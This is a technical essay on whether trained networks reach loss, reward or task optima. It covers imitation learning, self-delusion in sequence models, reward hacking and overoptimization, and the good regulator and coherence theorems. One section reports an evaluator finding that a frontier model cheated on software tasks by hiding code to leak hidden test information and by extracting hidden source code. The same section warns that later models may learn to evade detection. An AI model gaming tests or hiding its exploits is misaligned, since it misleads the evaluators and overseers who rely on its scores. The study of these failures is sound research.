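Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner picks any policy from a fixed list that matches all n recordings. A policy that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction q of the expert's episodes matches all n recordings with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). If the list has a million policies and n is 1,000, the chance that any policy with q above 1.9% matches them all is less than 1%. The learner therefore almost certainly copies the expert throughout at least 98.1% of the expert's episodes. The same figure applies when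 the learner acts on its own, however many steps an episode has, because its episodes are identical to the expert's until it first departs from them.

If the total score for an episode lies between 0 and 1, the learner's average score is at most 0.019 below the expert's, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000. If each step is worth up to one point, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than T².

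The result requires that the number of policies on the list not grow with the episode length T. A learner can meet this condition by using one rule at every step, but not by picking a separate rule for each step, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with T. The list must also contain the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that in practice it often doesn't, for example because a self-driving car's sensors and a human driver's eyes provide different information.

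A different calculation applies when the expert's choices are partly random. Let ε be the learner's total excess log loss over an episode. By Pinsker's inequality, the learner's average score falls below the expert's by at most √(ε/2) times the range of possible scores. This bound includes the effect of the learner's mistakes on its later inputs, because the inequality compares the probabilities of entire episodes.

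### Predictors that treat their own actions as evidence

Both calculations assume that an action has the same consequences on average whoever takes it. This assumption fails if the expert acts on information that the learner can't see.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't mention the expert's knowledge. At the population optimum, where its excess loss is zero, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened and then predicts a prize with certainty.

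Now suppose the model chooses a box by sampling from its own prediction, and it picks box 1. In the records, box 1 always contained the prize when the expert opened it, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. It treats its own arbitrary choice as evidence about where the prize is, which Ortega and colleagues call a *self-delusion*. If the box contains a frog, the model is in a situation that had zero probability in training, so minimal loss does not constrain what it does next.

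The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the location of the prize and a the box opened. Ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ)P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′)P(θ′), summed over locations θ′,

which is 1 when θ = a. This is right for the expert, whose choice depends on θ. The model's choice doesn't depend on θ, so the factor P(a | θ) has to go. Writing do(a) for an action that the model itself chose,

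P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2,

and the predicted probability of a prize is also 1/2. What the model finds in the box still counts as evidence. Only the fact that it chose the box does not.

With repeated choices, a delusion also leads to bad actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model conditions on its own choices, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other, by six. A failure to pay out divides those odds by three. The net effect is to double the odds, so the model assigns a machine a higher probability of being the best each time it plays that machine and gets no payout. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, the model settled on a wrong machine. When it treated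 its choices as interventions, it had mostly settled on the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Making this correction directly requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert, but a model can learn to make it through a different kind of training. The model predicts the expert's action, then takes its own action, and the environment responds. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on how much probability the model gave that action. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion persists however much data the model has.

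A fixed set of recordings can't provide this training. If the model's action differs from the expert's, the recording doesn't show what would have followed, and the hidden fact may be different in another recording. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests using recordings to learn the structure of a task, which takes the most data, and then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of fine-tuning on interactions.

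Self-delusion may matter little when the observations already reveal the hidden facts, but it could contribute to the error-prone runs of language models described above. In most text, several mistakes on a page suggest a careless writer, so a good predictor should expect more mistakes, even if it made the earlier ones itself. This explanation is plausible, but those experiments didn't establish it.

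Inputs that depend on hidden facts can also mislead an imitator. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated robot in a maze with a compass that responds to both the robot's hidden orientation and the wind. The compass affects nothing, but it helps predict the expert's actions because they depend on the orientation. If an imitator uses every available input, the wind will therefore affect where it goes.

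### From a population optimum to a task optimum

When the new inputs come from the world, an exact population optimum remains an optimal predictor if every deployment situation has some probability in training and the correct output probabilities stay the same. For a network that is only near the optimum, C must also be small enough that Cε is negligible. In both cases, the system must still use its predictions to choose the best actions under the task's scoring rule.

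When a system's actions change its inputs and the expert it learned from had no hidden information, a system at the exact population optimum reproduces the expert's behaviour, so it has no errors to compound. To perform well, a near-optimal system needs either a low error per episode, or a low error in the situations its own actions lead to and an expert who can recover from those situations. If the expert had hidden information, even an exact optimum is not enough, and the system must also treat its own actions as interventions.

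Imitation reaches a task optimum only if the expert is optimal. The expert at the slot machines earns an average of 0.55 per round, while always playing the best machine would earn 0.75.

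## When training maximises a reward

Unlike an imitator, a reinforcement learner can outperform the expert. For example, it would settle on the best of the five slot machines if it tried each one often enough.

The three kinds of optimum have counterparts when training maximises a reward. Suppose a delivery robot trains in ten mazes that a program generated at random. A policy that memorises ten routes may earn the highest reward in those mazes and fail in any other. The counterpart of the population-loss optimum is a policy with the highest expected reward over all the mazes the program can generate. Even that policy may not do what the designers want. They care about a *true reward*, such as whether the parcel arrives undamaged, but training uses a *proxy reward* that a computer can calculate, such as how quickly the robot reaches the exit.

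Let J(π) be the expected total proxy reward of policy π over the training environments, and call a policy that maximises J a *reward optimum*. Training may not reach a reward optimum, and a reward optimum may score poorly on the true reward.

### Rewards the learner never sees

In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, whatever the network predicted. A reinforcement learner sees only the reward for the action it took. If it never tries the best action, it gets no sign that this action is better than the ones it has tried.

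Suppose action A has a reward of 1 and action B a reward of 2, and the policy starts out choosing B with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. It first tries B after a million attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that it never tries B in its first million attempts.

Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models on rewards, adjust the policy in the direction that raises J. Let θ be B's logit, the adjustable number that sets its probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then J = 1 + p, and

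dJ/dθ = p(1 − p),

which is about one in a million. The policy earns only half the highest possible reward, yet the gradient is almost zero, so someone watching the training curve could easily think that training had finished. Even with the exact gradient and a learning rate of 1, it would take about a million updates to raise p to 1/2. Starting from p = 1%, it would take only about 110.

Forced exploration solves this small problem. A learner that picks at random 2% of the time tries B about once in 100 attempts and soon discovers that it gives a higher reward. But if the higher reward requires one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, choosing at random finds it only about once in a million attempts. Training can reinforce only answers the model sometimes produces, so what a language model learns from rewards depends heavily on its coverage before this stage. Geodesic's *Toy models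 of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first.

### Turner's argument and the replies

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing it without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

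Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm converges to a reward optimum. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world had a huge reward, its value would eventually spread to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible agent explores that thoroughly.

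On his account, reward in practice makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. For example, if a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, and those were probably about rubbish, not the button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it less likely to deal with rubbish in future.

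Turner also considers the objection that training selects for high reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. The CoinRun agents that ran to the right instead of to the coin are an example of this ambiguity.

This reply works only while reward and task coincide. Suppose human raters supply the reward and sometimes prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A policy that predicts what the raters will like then gets more reward than one that aims for correct answers, and training favours that behaviour as soon as the model produces it. Better exploration and longer training make the model more likely to find such behaviour. Critics of Turner's essay therefore expect stronger training to bring policies closer to reward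 maximisation, even if no training run reaches the exact optimum.

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this disagreement into a toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those where the model reasons about how it will be graded and those where it uses a skill specific to the task. Suppose the first kind make up a share p of attempts and earn Δ more reward on average. The gradient on the logit of p is then p(1 − p)Δ, as in the two-action example, where Δ was 1. If both kinds earn equal reward, the gradient is zero and training does not directly favour either.

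The number of training environments matters because a habit of thinking about the grader can carry over from one environment to the next. In the simulations, reward-seeking won if there were enough environments, even when it was rare at first. The rarer it was, the more environments it took. This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills. Nobody has yet shown that these assumptions hold for large models, and the toy model doesn't test them.

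Another difference from Turner's robot is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since said he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

How close a policy comes to the reward optimum is a separate question from what goals it has. A lookup table with the best action for every training situation earns the highest possible reward without representing reward at all, while an agent that cares only about reward may lack the skill to get much of it. To apply a theorem that assumes the highest possible J, we need evidence that the policy's score is close to the maximum, and evidence about its motives can't replace this.

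### Proxies with the wrong optimum

If training does find the reward optimum, whether this is good for the designers depends on the proxy reward used in training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, increasing the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

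Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is the number of rooms cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, at 1 each, it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the true reward. A plan with a higher proxy reward leads by at least 1, and cleaning the kitchen adds only 1 to the other plan's true reward.

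The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time gets a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is simplest when a policy can choose at random between two other policies at the start and then follow the chosen one. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Take a best and a worst policy, and let mixture λ follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any policy π has the same proxy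 reward as some mixture and the same true reward as some mixture. If these were mixtures 0.6 and 0.8, for example, then mixture 0.7 would have a higher proxy reward than π but a lower true reward, so the proxy would be hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every π, which means both rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the highest proxy reward, so considering only near-optimal policies doesn't avoid it. But if the choice is restricted to a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as in the cleaning example without randomness.

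Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strict standard. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it ranks wrongly are ones that training would never find. They give the example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability therefore doesn't imply that training will make things worse.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy but maximising it gives a lower true reward than that policy does. Suppose each cleaning plan is a single action and the reference robot cleans each room with probability 1/2, so its true reward is 1.5. A robot that maximises the attic-only proxy may leave the other rooms dirty and score 1, so that proxy is hackable. Maximising the proxy for the attic and bedroom guarantees at least 2, so that proxy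 isn't hackable, even though it fails the stricter test once randomness is allowed.

### How true reward changes during optimisation

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much optimisation a learned proxy could withstand. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true ("gold") reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels and supply the proxy reward.

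They then optimised the proxy in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where the constants α and β differ between the methods. The gold reward first rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. With best-of-n sampling the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the gains have disappeared. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (values chosen for illustration), the peak is at about 150 samples per question and the gains are gone at about 24 million.

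Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

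Random error in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the true reward rises half as much as the proxy and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore infer that the noise has some other form or that another mechanism is involved.

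One likely cause is that the reward model is itself a predictor, and optimisation changes its inputs. It was trained on answers from the starting policy, but optimisation favours answers that were rare or absent in its training data. Best-of-n sampling produces no answer more than n times as often as the starting policy does, so by the transfer inequality, the reward model's average error on the selected answers can be up to n times its average error on the starting policy's answers. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees little even for a very accurate reward model.

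These experiments used models that are now very old, but later work supports parts of the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well when the gold reward was replaced with the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings smaller gains than the last.

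Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence from the starting policy and M the number of comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

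σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2sM)}),

where s is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first limit explains why the gain initially grows with the square root of K. The second means that more optimisation eventually stops helping unless the data also grow, and that data help very slowly. If s = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

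The theory predicts that the true reward will plateau, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it fell. The theory bounds what any policy could gain from the data, and its proof uses the expected true reward given the data as the proxy. Raising this ideal proxy can't lower the expected true reward, so the fall must come from differences between the trained reward model and the ideal proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they reached grew roughly as √log M, though a formula using log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the limit works in reinforcement learning.

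### Cheating and the scoring rule

Recent frontier models also exploit gaps between a score and what it is supposed to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its documentation for the model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

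This doesn't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. It may have learned only to make tests pass by any available means. METR's tests also don't establish which training rewards, if any, led to the cheating. *Physics of RL* mentions that researchers have seen models reason explicitly about reward without having been set up to do so, but those models may value reward either for itself or as a means to something else.

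METR's results show how much a performance figure can depend on the scoring rule. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR calculated the 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
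| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

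METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for software that may not work, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems.

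As with penalties for wrong answers, the scoring rule determines which policy scores highest. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 40% of the time, or use an exploit that passes the tests 90% of the time. If every exploit counts as a failure, honest work scores higher. If the evaluator catches only half of the exploits, cheating has an expected score of 45% and scores higher than honest work. The evaluator has to catch more than about 56% of exploits for honest work to score higher.

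If developers train on such a score, a policy can also raise its score by making its exploits harder to detect. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. METR warned that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection.

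## What the good regulator and coherence theorems assume

The good regulator and coherence theorems assume that a system succeeds in some respect, and conclude that it must contain a model of its surroundings or act as if it maximised expected utility. None of them involves training. To apply one to a trained network, we need to know how successful the system has to be, in which situations, and whether any kind of training would make a network that successful.

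### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state s follows a fixed probability distribution. A regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). The regulator's policy is a set of probabilities p(r|s), and it succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible, measured by the entropy

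H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimises H(Z) chooses its action as a deterministic function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They infer that to regulate successfully and efficiently, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

Suppose that in some state the regulator randomises between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Moving some probability to the action with the more common outcome makes the outcome probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy. For example, going from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers it from 0.673 to 0.611 nats. So all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which makes its action a deterministic function of the state.

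The second step relies on simplicity. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that regulators that are not models may be just as successful, but call them unnecessarily complex. They also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the result without this assumption.

A constant action is also a deterministic function of the state. Suppose a regulator can open or close a shutter. A room's temperature follows the weather when the shutter is open and stays at 15°C when it is closed. If the regulator always closes the shutter, the temperature has zero entropy, so the regulator counts as a model of the weather even though it needs no information about it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls this the theorem's classic pitfall. Minimal entropy also doesn't require a useful outcome. *A Straightforward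 Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F (177°C), which would count as a good regulator.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't fit the proof, because it senses the outcome, the room's temperature, and not the disturbances that change it. Conant and Ashby call such regulation primitive because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond, and they mostly discuss regulators that sense disturbances directly.

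The good regulator theorem covers one distribution of states, one outcome function and one goal. It assumes that the regulator exactly minimises the entropy of outcomes. This is not quite the same as optimal task performance, because entropy isn't an average of scores. If a regulator holds a room at exactly 15°C for half the year and exactly 25°C for the other half, the temperature doesn't vary within either season, but its entropy over the whole year is 0.69 nats. Minimising training loss or population loss doesn't minimise the entropy of outcomes unless the loss measures it. Even if developers trained a network on this entropy, a network that was only close to the minimum could still randomise. If it produced a second outcome 1% of the time, the entropy would be only 0.056 nats.

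Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator in a deterministic setting. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of pairs of agent and environment states that lies entirely within the desired states and that the agent and environment never leave once in it. An observer can then attribute to an agent in state x the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in this set. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new inputs, because the agent and environment stay in the set.

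Virgo and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the agent to handle a range of tasks, and its conclusion is correspondingly weak. A doorstop has only one state, so it can be interpreted as always having the same belief, that the door is in an acceptable position. They accept this result but call the doorstop's model trivial, unlike that of a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. The theorem guarantees that such an interpretation exists, but not that it is useful.

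### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that Conant and Ashby's regulator receives the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that copied its input would count as a model.

He first lets the regulator see only an observation x, and replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility. The *posterior* is the probability distribution over the system's states given x. If two observations lead to the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem, so an optimal regulator without needless variation takes the same action after both. It therefore behaves like a regulator that works out the posterior and then acts on it. This describes only its behaviour, which a lookup table from observations to actions could reproduce.

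To get a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth splits its task into two stages. It sees x and stores some information M. It then learns which of many "games" it is playing, meaning which decision problem it faces, and has to act on M and this later information alone. He assumes that:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions in every game;
- M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow;
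- for any two different posteriors, there is at least one game in which the best action differs.

It follows that M contains exactly the information in the posterior. If two observations lead to different posteriors, some game requires different actions after them, so M has to differ too. If they lead to the same posterior, the same actions are optimal in every game, and storing any difference between them would waste memory. (For simplicity, Wentworth's proof also assumes that the optimal strategy is unique.)

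The optional bet on a coin shows that what a regulator must store depends on the family of games. Suppose the regulator sees a record of earlier symbols, stores something, and then learns the penalty L for a wrong bet. If L is always 3, it needs to store only whether the probability of H is above 0.75. If L can take any value, it has to distinguish a record that makes H 70% likely from one that makes it 72% likely. For example, if L is 2.45, it should abstain after the first record and bet after the second.

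The theorem therefore assumes a task optimum over a rich family of goals, and a high average score is not enough to meet that assumption. A regulator that stored 71% after both records would make a mistake only when L was between 2.33 and 2.57, and the mistake would lower its score by at most 0.035 on average. If L were in that range in one round in a thousand, the regulator's average score would fall by at most 0.000035. A near-optimal regulator can therefore have a coarser memory than the theorem requires, especially for distinctions that rarely matter.

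The theorem separately assumes that the regulator uses minimal memory. High scores don't imply this, because a regulator that stored the whole record would decide just as well. Ordinary training doesn't usually penalise stored information, and a transformer can look back at the earlier text when it learns what the question is. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth himself calls the memory restriction somewhat artificial and notes that the theorem doesn't include a selection process.

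One reader commented under the original post that it could be used to prove, at least under plausible conditions, things about neural networks such as that those trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. The theorem shows this only for a network that is optimal on every task in a rich family and stores no more information than it needs.

### The internal model principle

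*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) gives a more precise result for regulators that sense their own errors. It showed that a regulator that continues to work when the system's parameters change slightly needs feedback from the variable it controls and an internal model of the signals it has to follow or counteract. Francis and Wonham returned to the subject in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

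A heater shows what the model consists of. Let T be a room's temperature above that of the outside air, u the heating power and a the rate at which heat leaks out, so that

dT/dt = u − aT.

The target is T = 20. If a is exactly 1, a constant u of 20 holds the room at the target without feedback. But if a rises to 1.1, the room settles at 18.2. Feedback alone brings the room close to the target but leaves some error. If the heater's power is K times the current error, u = K(20 − T), then for a = 1 the room settles at 18 with K = 9 and at 19.8 with K = 99.

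An *integral* controller instead changes the power at a rate proportional to the error:

du/dt = k(20 − T).

The power stops changing only when T is exactly 20, whatever the value of a. The controller's stored value of u is its internal model, and it stays constant when the error is zero, as the target does. To follow a target that varies as a sine wave, the controller would need an internal oscillation of the same frequency. The internal model covers only how the target and the disturbances change over time. Engineers don't have to program the controller with the rate at which the room leaks heat, because feedback brings u to the right value (20 for a = 1 and 22 for a = 1.1).

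*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a more general version for systems that move in steps between a finite number of states. It assumes that regulation is perfect once the system has settled, and that the controller receives an outside signal only when there is an error. After settling, the controller's next state therefore depends only on its current one. It also assumes that any two states of the outside world eventually lead to different controller states. If two world states ever occurred with the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases from then on, which contradicts this assumption. So each state of the world has its own controller state, and the controller's states follow one another in the same order as the world's.

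This argument assumes error feedback, but Wonham can derive it if regulation remains perfect for every parameter value in a large enough set. As the parameters vary, the world and the controlled system must run through all their possible states. The controller's next state can then depend only on its own current state.

In task terms, the premise is zero regret on every system in a family, where any error counts against the controller. A small average error doesn't satisfy this premise. The controller with K = 99 is only 0.2 degrees off target and has no internal model. If the scoring rule ignored errors below half a degree, this controller would be a task optimum. Training a network in simulations with randomly varied parameters provides a suitable family of systems, but it still rewards a small average error rather than exact regulation.

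The principle can also hold in cases that nobody would call control. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* gives the example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Each is a model of the other in Wonham's sense, although moving the hands of one doesn't affect the other. The theorem requires the controller's states to match the world's, but it doesn't require the controller to influence the world. It also describes the controller only while the system is in a good state, so it doesn't show that the controller models the bad states it might have to recover from. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects this kind of model with Bayesian belief updating, but according to Virgo and colleagues, that result requires the controller to fully observe the system it controls.

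### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, is about rules for making decisions when the true state of the world is unknown. One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The theorem gives conditions under which every undominated rule is optimal for some *prior*, a set of probabilities for the states. Its simplest form assumes that there are finitely many states, that rules may randomise, and that the set of achievable scores includes its boundary.

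Suppose a player faces a coin that lands H either 70% or 90% of the time, sees one toss, and may then bet on H at a penalty of 3. These are the average scores of five rules:

| Rule | 70% coin | 90% coin |
|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only after seeing H | −0.14 | 0.54 |
| Always bet | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Bet only after seeing T | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Ignore the toss and bet 10% of the time | −0.02 | 0.06 |

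The rule "bet only after T" is dominated, because ignoring the toss and betting 10% of the time does equally well on the 90% coin and better on the 70% coin. The first three rules are undominated, and each is optimal for some prior. For example, "bet only after H" is optimal if the prior probability of the 70% coin is between 0.5 and about 0.79.

To prove this, we plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the different states. Since a player can mix any two rules at random, the points form a convex region. An undominated rule lies on the region's upper-right edge, where we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The line's slope determines how to weight the states so that this rule has the highest weighted score. These weights are never negative, and once we scale them to add up to one, they are the prior.

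The conclusion is trivial for a network that minimises average loss on one distribution, because its training distribution already gives each state a probability and the network is optimal for that prior by definition. The theorem doesn't show that the network represents the prior internally.

The theorem also doesn't work in reverse unless the prior gives every state a positive probability. Suppose a light shows which coin is in play, red for the 70% coin and green for the 90% coin, and the red light never comes on in training. A network that always bets gets the best possible average score in training, but it is dominated by one that bets only when the light is green, because betting when the light is red loses 0.2 per round. If the red light came on rarely, this mistake would barely lower the average score. Avoiding all dominated rules therefore requires an exact optimum on a distribution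 that includes every state. Training only gets close to the optimum, and its distribution usually leaves out some states.

### Expected utility and money pumps

Wald's theorem takes the scores as given. The utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, also from the 1940s, derives them from preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. It has four premises:

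- *completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent;
- *transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z;
- *independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them it prefers;
- *continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

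If all four premises hold, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The premises apply to every pair of lotteries, including ones that nobody will ever offer. They require the agent's preferences to be consistent but place no requirement on its performance. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, as Wentworth notes, so they aren't necessarily the agent's own.

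Money-pump arguments aim to show why an agent should satisfy such conditions. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to exchange an option for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to exchange A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with A again and £3 less. The loss occurs only if someone offers the exchanges in this order and the agent doesn't foresee the later offers.

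Training can miss such a cycle. Suppose A is worth 3 points, B 2 and C 1, and the training tasks offer A or B, and B or C, but never A or C. A network can choose perfectly in training and still choose C over A when first offered both. If the missing choice makes up one task in a million, choosing wrongly lowers the average score by 0.000002 points. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for 10 options to 499,500 for 1,000, and there are infinitely many lotteries over even two outcomes. Whether a network extends a consistent ranking to pairs it hasn't seen depends on its inductive bias.

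Exactly minimising population loss can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose that a third of the people in the training data rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that predicts a random person's choice between two options with zero excess loss gives each of these majority choices a probability of 2/3. A system that always acts on the model's most likely prediction therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

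A task optimum rules out the cycle if the tasks include the whole sequence of exchanges and the score is the value of what the system holds at the end, including its money. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists similar assumptions for a simplified coherence theorem. The assumptions are that the environment selects agents by how much of some measurable resource they accumulate, and that their actions are bets made and settled in this resource. The best agents then maximise the expected amount of the resource. But the theorem assumes that such a resource exists, and real environments don't always contain one. In biology, for instance, reproductive fitness is a useful description but not a quantity that organisms can directly hold or trade.

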